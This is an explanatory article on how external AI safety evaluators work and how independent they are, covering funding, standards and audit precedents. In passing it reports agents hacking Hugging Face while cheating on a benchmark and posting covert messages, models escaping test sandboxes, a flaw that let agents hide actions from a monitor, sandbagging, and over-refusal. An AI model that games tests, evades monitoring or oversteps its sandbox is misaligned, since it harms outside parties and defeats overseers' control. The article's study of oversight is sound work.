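# Independence Standards for Safety Evaluators of AI Models

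## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and why it became a dispute

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured attempt to find out what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer can keep it under control. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their own models before release and usually publish some of the results in a document called a system card. They also let external evaluators do part of the work. These are people or organizations outside the company that test its models or examine its safety practices, and the developer they examine is called the company under review. For years few people outside the industry paid external evaluators much attention. In 2026 executives, researchers and the US government all began to point to them as a safeguard, and a public dispute began over the terms on which they work.

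### What an evaluation tests

In most evaluations, researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some of these tests measure capability and others look for bad behaviour. Other evaluations examine the company's own safety measures.

A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it would do it unprompted. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, where enough skill might help someone build a weapon. If the result is worrying, the developer can make the public version of the model refuse certain requests. Good tests of this kind can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester explained that his team would have to buy information about serious, unpublished software flaws on the exploit market to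 test a model on them responsibly. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

A behaviour test measures what a model does when it has a choice. In a simple one, evaluators give a task to an agent (a model that carries out many steps on a computer with little supervision), forbid one shortcut, and count how often the agent takes it anyway. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, which is harder to catch.

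A review of safeguards examines the company around the model rather than the model itself. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Test questions put to the model would probably have missed both problems, because both were in the software around it.

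It is uncertain how much any of these exercises can establish. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to a system and then to many agents at once. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Still, Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. But a favourable result describes a model's behaviour under particular conditions, so readers need to know what those conditions were and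 who set them.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors in older industries classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. First-party evaluation, in which a company tests itself, is still the core of the work at the leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures meant to contain them. In an October 2024 speech, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected to relying on such work because companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (quoted in Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

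In a second-party evaluation, a customer or business partner tests the model. A hospital, for example, might try a model on its own records before signing a contract. The hospital wants an honest answer, but mainly about its own use. In a third-party evaluation, the tester neither builds the model nor buys it. The Frontier Model Forum expects such assessments to help confirm a company's safety claims, add independence of method and supplement in-house expertise, though it recommends them only "where appropriate".

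The label "third-party" covers quite different arrangements. At the 2024 workshop where Chowdhury spoke, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI listed what her company counted under it: red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to discover how it fails; assessments of particular risks by specialists, including government institutes; and independent research, some of it funded by OpenAI. A third-party evaluator can also be a business partner of the developer it evaluates. When Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to evaluate it from the inside, the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

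Evaluation also differs from audit and certification, although people in the field often use the words loosely. An evaluation yields a finding, for example that a model solved a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. An audit compares conduct with a criterion set beforehand. It might check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy. Certification adds a formal statement that a product or firm meets a standard, from a body that can refuse to give it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜV, as an example for AI. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and the system later spread to vehicles and medical devices.

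Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, told the 2024 workshop that the AI field had little standardisation of audits or certification and little accountability for audited companies. Some researchers prefer the wider term "assurance" for work that examines both how a developer builds a system and what the system does. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing evaluation resources cover both.

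### The organisations

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models from outside. A handful of them come up in almost every dispute.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is probably the best-known outside evaluator. Beth Barnes founded and runs the nonprofit, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with her. METR became known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete alone, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. It also investigates incidents and reviews safeguards. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how humans might lose control of AI systems and how to prevent it. Apollo Research, led by chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, focuses on deceptive behaviour. Transluce, led by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California,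 Berkeley, studies how models behave and how well evaluations capture that behaviour.

Commercial firms also do evaluation work. Vals AI benchmarks models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. Goodfire develops tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer.

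The US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

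Government bodies and nonprofits share tools. When the two institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, they used task sets from METR alongside the benchmarks LAB-Bench and Cybench, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 and whose members are nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 the network issued its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which UK AISI (2026) describes as the network's first such guidance and as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators.

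The evaluators have their own association, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Stosz chairs. The forum listed speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute for its launch event. At the event, it introduced AEF-1, its standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

### From the summer incidents to the September pledges

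Before 2026, external evaluation depended on voluntary promises and drew little attention. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, many leading companies signed commitments that included support for outside red teaming and third-party evaluation. That year OpenAI also promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outside evaluators usually tested models in the period before public release.

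By June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was asking for more than that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Decoder reports that he wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, similar to US aviation regulation, which requires aircraft to pass inspection before they fly.

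In July, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR later began investigating Anthropic's incidents, Tom's Guide reports.

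The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, so a check at public release would have come too late. Hobbhahn told Axios that month that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators argued for testing during training instead. What the public knew about these events depended on how much OpenAI showed its investigators. In a letter to the company dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether it had withheld any information from METR and Redwood, and how it had overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites.

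Three days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for slowing the industry down. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack had done little economic damage, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its developers' wishes, might be able to take over the entire internet. The first step of his plan was for each frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These external evaluators would work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

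Amodei wanted embedded evaluators because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this sentence as the most telling in Amodei's essay. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals and called on governments to require them to do the same.

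Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, as paraphrased in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Within weeks the idea was included in a voluntary White House accord, and more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter about the conditions evaluators should insist on. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Safety researchers said the access was far narrower than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

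### What the quarrel is about

The company under review usually chooses the evaluator, grants the access and negotiates the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, feared that evaluators working on their premises might carry trade secrets to rivals, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

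Money is the most familiar form of influence. Koivula and Tlaie list fees, reliance on repeat contracts with one developer, shares in the company and the prospect of a job there later. An evaluator that takes no fees may still depend on a company's goodwill. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Ties can also be personal. Evaluators and company staff come from the same small pool of specialists, and some share offices or are friends. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

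A company can also influence an evaluator who has no loyalty to it by deciding how long the work lasts, which models and records it covers, which employees may talk to the evaluator, and what the public gets to read. Contact between employees and evaluators has already caused friction. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

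Government evaluators face different pressures. They compete with the industry for technical staff, some work with intelligence agencies, and they serve governments with aims beyond safety. NIST, for instance, describes CAISI's part in the international network as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

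## What independence means and what it adds to a verdict

### In fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact when neither the company under review nor anyone else with a stake in the verdict influences its judgement. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect such influence. Outsiders rarely see the thinking and meetings that determine independence in fact, but they can judge independence in appearance from contracts, shareholdings and past jobs.

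An evaluator can appear impartial without being so, and the reverse is also possible. A tester who owns shares in a developer may still judge its model honestly, but a reader who learns of the shares has reason to doubt the judgement. Another tester with no visible ties may soften a finding to spare a friend at the company, and nobody outside will know. The shares are a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Most rules on independence deal with conflicts of interest because motives can't be inspected.

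Independence has several parts. Organisational independence means that the company does not own the evaluator, appoint its board or direct its managers. Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on pleasing the company. Personal independence means that the people doing the work hold no shares in the company, are not waiting for a job offer from it, and are not judging the work of a spouse or close friend. Editorial independence means that the evaluator decides what it concludes and publishes. A tenured professor with no money from the industry would still lack editorial independence if she tested a model under a contract that let the developer veto her paper.

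It also matters whom the evaluator is independent of. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* applies five roles from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, to AI audits. A responsible party answers for the thing under examination, a measurer measures it against criteria, an engaging party commissions the work, a practitioner provides independent assurance, and the intended users rely on the practitioner's report. One organisation may hold several roles. A frontier AI company is the responsible party for its model, usually commissions the review, and often does much of the measuring. The practitioner can therefore be a separate organisation and still do work the company commissioned, using the company's own measurements.

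### What independence does not guarantee

An independent evaluator can still be wrong. When METR did a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning o3 could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. METR also warned that it had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes both warnings and concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. The result could therefore have misled readers even if OpenAI had no influence over METR's judgement.

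Competence is separate from independence, since an evaluator with no ties to the industry may know too little about biology or computer security to write a good test. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, wants policymakers to develop a framework of skills for people who provide AI assurance, and wants overseeing bodies to assess providers against it regularly. Independence can also conflict with access. Kim and colleagues point out that outside auditors may lack critical data, while inside auditors may have conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds two conditions, enough resources and real influence over the developer's decisions, and warns that without them embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

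A dependent evaluator can be right. A company's own staff usually know its model best and have the fullest access to it. Anthropic itself disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, and few readers would have found the disclosure less believable because it came from the company.

Independence helps readers who cannot check a finding themselves decide how far to believe it, though it does not make the finding true.

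### Why company influence lowers the weight of a report

The case against company-influenced reviews has three premises: the company gains from a favourable verdict, whoever designs or staffs a review can influence it, and readers cannot detect that influence in the report. If all three are true, a reader should give the report less weight than the same report from an independent evaluator.

A developer gains from a favourable verdict, which it can show to customers, investors and legislators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. But developers also have reasons to want bad news, because a flattering evaluator is useless for finding flaws to fix. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR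 a cycle in which developers test, fix what they find and test again before deciding on release. OpenAI (2025) said it let Anthropic test its models partly to "help surface gaps that might otherwise be missed", and in 2026 it patched flaws that METR and Redwood had found in its monitoring system.

This is a good reason to believe companies want to learn the truth in private, but a weaker reason to trust what they publish. An engineer wants to hear about a fault while there is time to fix it. Close to a release date, or when nobody knows how to fix the fault, the company still gains from a favorable public verdict. A company could serve both interests by using harsh testers internally and lenient ones for the results it publishes.

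**Whoever designs or staffs a review can influence it, even without bribery.** Somebody has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the passing score, and reasonable people choose differently. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models on Anthropic's behalf and wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that designing test scenarios "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Their scores depended heavily on which behaviours their automated tester happened to probe, starting from a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 prompts, and they warned that the absolute values were not meaningful. A company that chose the prompts could change such a score without lying. It can also choose the evaluator whose methods suit it. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from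 killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees a possible conflict of interest in the contracts that evaluators sign with the companies they evaluate.

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that professional norms restrain evaluators. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the firm's experts have spent decades building public reputations, which makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise materially harder". That is plausible, although the firm is describing its own service. But reputation restrains evaluators only if readers are likely to detect when they have been influenced. Evaluators also have a reputation among the companies that decide whether to invite them back, and being known as harsh may not help them there. Older professions also have licences and disciplinary boards. AI evaluation has little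 of this so far, and Partnership on AI is still asking policymakers to prioritise developing professional standards.

**Readers cannot detect the influence.** Several proposals aim to change that. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting an audit's context, in which evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and in which contexts the results hold, so that readers can judge whether the design, metrics and data suit the purpose. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators register their plan before testing and justify every later departure from it, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Other researchers can also repeat a test to see whether they get the same answer.

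The premise is too strong when the model and the test are both public, because these checks then work well. Anyone who can pay for the computing can rerun a public benchmark. The premise is much more plausible for embedded reviews and pre-release tests, because outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that the company has not released, or on internal records that it will not show. Disclosure is also incomplete, because a registered plan lists the tests that the evaluator meant to run but need not list those it gave up while negotiating the contract.

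The argument therefore supports giving less weight to reports that a company has influenced, but it gives no reason to ignore them. The less of the evaluation an outsider can repeat, the less weight the report should get.

### An illustration in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the discount might be. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

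Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a test passes 95% of safe models. An independent evaluator running the test also passes 20% of unsafe models by mistake. A dependent evaluator, who chooses gentler tasks or gives the model the benefit of the doubt, passes 60% of them. The reader's new estimate after a pass is

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(pass).

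If 300 of 1,000 models are unsafe, the independent evaluator passes 60 of them, along with 665 of the 700 safe models. About 8% of the 725 models it passes are therefore unsafe. The dependent evaluator passes the same 665 safe models but 180 unsafe ones, so about 21% of the models it passes are unsafe. A pass from the independent evaluator lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe from 30% to about 8%, while a pass from the dependent evaluator lowers it only to about 21%.

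A fail from a dependent evaluator keeps most of its value to readers, unlike a pass, which loses much of it. The independent evaluator fails 240 unsafe models and 35 safe ones, so its fail raises the estimate to about 87%. The dependent evaluator fails 120 unsafe models and the same 35 safe ones, so its fail still raises the estimate to about 77%. A dependent evaluator's fail might even be worth more than an independent evaluator's. If the dependent evaluator is so lenient that it fails only 1% of safe models, its fail raises the estimate to about 94%.

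The same arithmetic shows why independence in appearance matters. Suppose the evaluator is independent, but the reader cannot tell and sees an even chance that the company has influenced it. The reader should then expect 40% of unsafe models to pass, so a pass lowers the estimated chance that the model is unsafe only to about 15%, even though the evaluator's work was honest.

Limited access and company control over publication can also make a pass less reliable, even when the evaluator is independent. If an independent evaluator misses 60% of unsafe models because it lacks access, a model it passes has a 21% chance of being unsafe, the same as one passed by the dependent evaluator. If a company hires two independent evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes a pass whenever at least one of them gives one, 36% of unsafe models will get a published pass. A reader who sees only that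 pass should put the risk at about 13%, although both evaluators were independent.

Nobody knows the pass rates of real evaluators, because there is no agreed list of unsafe models to check them against. The example can show which way a reader should adjust, but not how far any actual report falls short.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to turn the idea of independence into working rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Transluce states on its *Governance* page that it founded the Forum and that the Forum's standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dates from 4 December 2025.

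AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist that evaluators fill in for a particular evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines clauses that contain two kinds of rule. The first kind sets a condition that the evaluation must meet, as in Section 2.2: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company under review. A developer's subsidiary could not truthfully make that statement about an evaluation of its parent, even if it openly disclosed the relationship.

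Other clauses require only disclosure. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Under item 3, the evaluator must disclose any shares that a competitor of the company under review holds in it. Item 5 is the question of whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Because this question is in the disclosure section, it seems that a yes must be reported but does not disqualify the evaluator.

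The standard is strictest about organisational and financial control, and for personal ties it mainly requires disclosure. It is also less strict about rivals than about the company under review. Section 2.2 covers only control by the system provider, so an evaluator controlled by a competitor would not violate it, though it would have to disclose the competitor's shares. Bak-Coleman considers this one of several glaring loopholes.

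The Forum counts work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adoption of the standard. METR filled in the checklist for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*.

### The open letter of September 2026

Six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter is not binding by itself, but its conditions fall into the same kinds as the clauses of AEF-1.

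| Condition | What it would forbid | What it would have people disclose | What companies would have to provide or allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful independence | Ownership or governance of the evaluator by frontier AI companies; other significant business with them; rewards that depend on the findings | Potential conflicts of interest, which evaluators should also mitigate | Full editorial control for the evaluator |
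| Differing viewpoints | Nothing specific | How conclusions differ among evaluators, and between evaluators and company staff | Several embedded organisations with relevant expertise |
| Transparency | Redactions without a time limit, or for reasons other than intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety | Methods, findings, the nature of the access and the wider terms of the evaluation | Narrow non-disclosure agreements; prompt, unfiltered contact with the board |
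| Protection from retaliation | Punishing evaluators, for example through lawsuits, for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions | Nothing specific | Funding that evaluators can trust to continue after an unflattering report |
| Access | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties; candid one-to-one talks with staff |

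The letter is stricter on ownership than section 2.2 of AEF-1. It rules out ownership or governance by all "frontier AI companies", so a subsidiary of the developer's rival would also be excluded. Its bar on other significant business could exclude Accenture too, because Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic.

The signatories are less strict about money and personal ties. They object to payment that depends on the findings, but a company may still pay its evaluator a fixed fee. They name no personal tie that would disqualify an evaluator. Shares, a former job or a marriage all fall under the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts, and the letter does not define mitigation. It might mean withdrawing from the evaluation, or only having a colleague check the work.

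When an evaluator only discloses a tie to an AI company, each reader has to guess how much the tie raised the chance that an unsafe model would pass, and most readers have no basis for the guess. Forbidding the tie removes this problem. But the pool of specialists is small, so a long list of forbidden ties could leave evaluators with fewer competent staff. That is a fair reason to prefer disclosure for weak ties, such as an old consulting job. It is much less convincing for ownership, since an evaluator can draw on industry experience without being owned by an AI company.

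### When rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. The exercise is a good test of the definition because each evaluator was a separate company from the one it evaluated.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious part, an agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, with the tested model's identity hidden in nearly all cases. The researchers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users too readily with clearly harmful requests, and that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Overall,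 they rated o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, though the same report lists o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In a test of hallucination, or made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

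Both evaluators did well on organisational independence, since neither company owned or directed the other. They also did well on editorial independence, since each wrote its own report, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. But every tester worked for a direct competitor of the company under review, so the answer to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment would have been yes for all of them. Under the conditions of the 2026 letter, neither company could have served as the other's embedded evaluator.

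A rival's interest is usually opposite to that of the company under review, so its praise deserves more trust than its criticism. Continuing the invented example, suppose a harsh rival passes only 70% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A pass from this rival lowers the risk that a model is unsafe from 30% to about 6%, compared with 8% for a pass from the independent evaluator. A fail raises the risk only to about 56%, because the rival fails so many safe models. On this reasoning, Anthropic's praise for o3 is stronger evidence than its criticism of GPT-4.1.

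However, the exercise was reciprocal, which weakens the reasoning. Each company knew that the other was testing its models at the same time, so each had a reason to be polite. Both also stood to gain if the public came to believe that AI companies can check one another. Anthropic's researchers concluded that no model from either developer was "egregiously misaligned", a verdict that suited both companies. The verdict may well be correct, but a reader cannot tell whether the testers were harsher because they were testing a rival or gentler because the rival was also testing them.

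The tests were slanted, though not necessarily from any motive. For one test, OpenAI reused attack prompts that its human testers had developed against particular OpenAI models, and it acknowledged that Claude's good results were therefore to be expected. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

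OpenAI nevertheless described Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's reasoning models as "external validation" of what it had found internally. In the same post, it promoted GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Anthropic was external to OpenAI, but OpenAI's examples of "independent evaluators" were CAISI and UK AISI.

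## Who pays the evaluator

Testing frontier models takes specialist staff and a great deal of computing power. The companies under review, investors, donors or governments pay for both. Each funder may want something from the evaluator, though not always a favourable verdict.

### Fees, credits, investors and grants

In the simplest arrangement, the company under review pays the evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. CNBC reports that Anthropic defended this by citing the urgency of the work, but said long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". A fixed fee doesn't itself reward a favourable report, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid an unfavourable one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor about to publish an unflattering report has to wonder,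 "Is my business going to dry up?"

If the fee depends on the findings, a lenient evaluator earns more from the current contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rejects such fees. Consulting work for the developer can also encourage leniency, even when the evaluation fee is fixed, because the evaluator may risk losing consulting income much larger than the fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture faces the same kind of pressure because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

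METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge customers by the token. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied access and tokens. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several companies also gave METR free access for research when it was not evaluating their models, and that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Free tokens are a weaker inducement than cash because they cannot pay salaries, but if a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or drop some of its research.

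Vals AI announced a $40 million venture capital round in August 2026, and its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Sacra's *Vals AI* lists the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor and puts the total raised since 2024 at $45 million. Venture investors need the business to grow quickly, and AI developers are among the most likely customers for a benchmarking firm. The investors have no obvious interest in any one model's score unless they also own shares in its developer.

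Vals's investors present its independence as part of the product. Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Investing in Vals* that every market eventually needs "an independent scorekeeper". 8VC, an earlier investor, wrote in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that the makers of measuring instruments like Vals's are "independent by construction", and cited credit rating agencies as a precedent. But rating agencies are a poor example of independence, because the companies and banks that issue debt pay many of them to rate it, and researchers have found signs that this affects the ratings.

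Most of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits that rely on grants and donations, which have grown fast. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, although the two figures measure slightly different things because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all.

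With that much money, an evaluator can afford to refuse payment from companies. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. It is also one of several nonprofits that plan to use their own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Public money plays a smaller part. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small share of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

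### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how payment affects evaluators comes from a study of factory pollution. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

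The rules already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

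*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants required to have such an audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the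 most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had received no warning. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty.

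Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The same firm behaved differently depending on who hired it, who paid it and whether anyone would check its work, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors choosing to join the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reporting, because it partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The plants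 had good reason to take an honest audit seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

The researchers introduced all the changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with re-checks. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, since auditors under the new system began reporting noticeably more pollution when that pay started.

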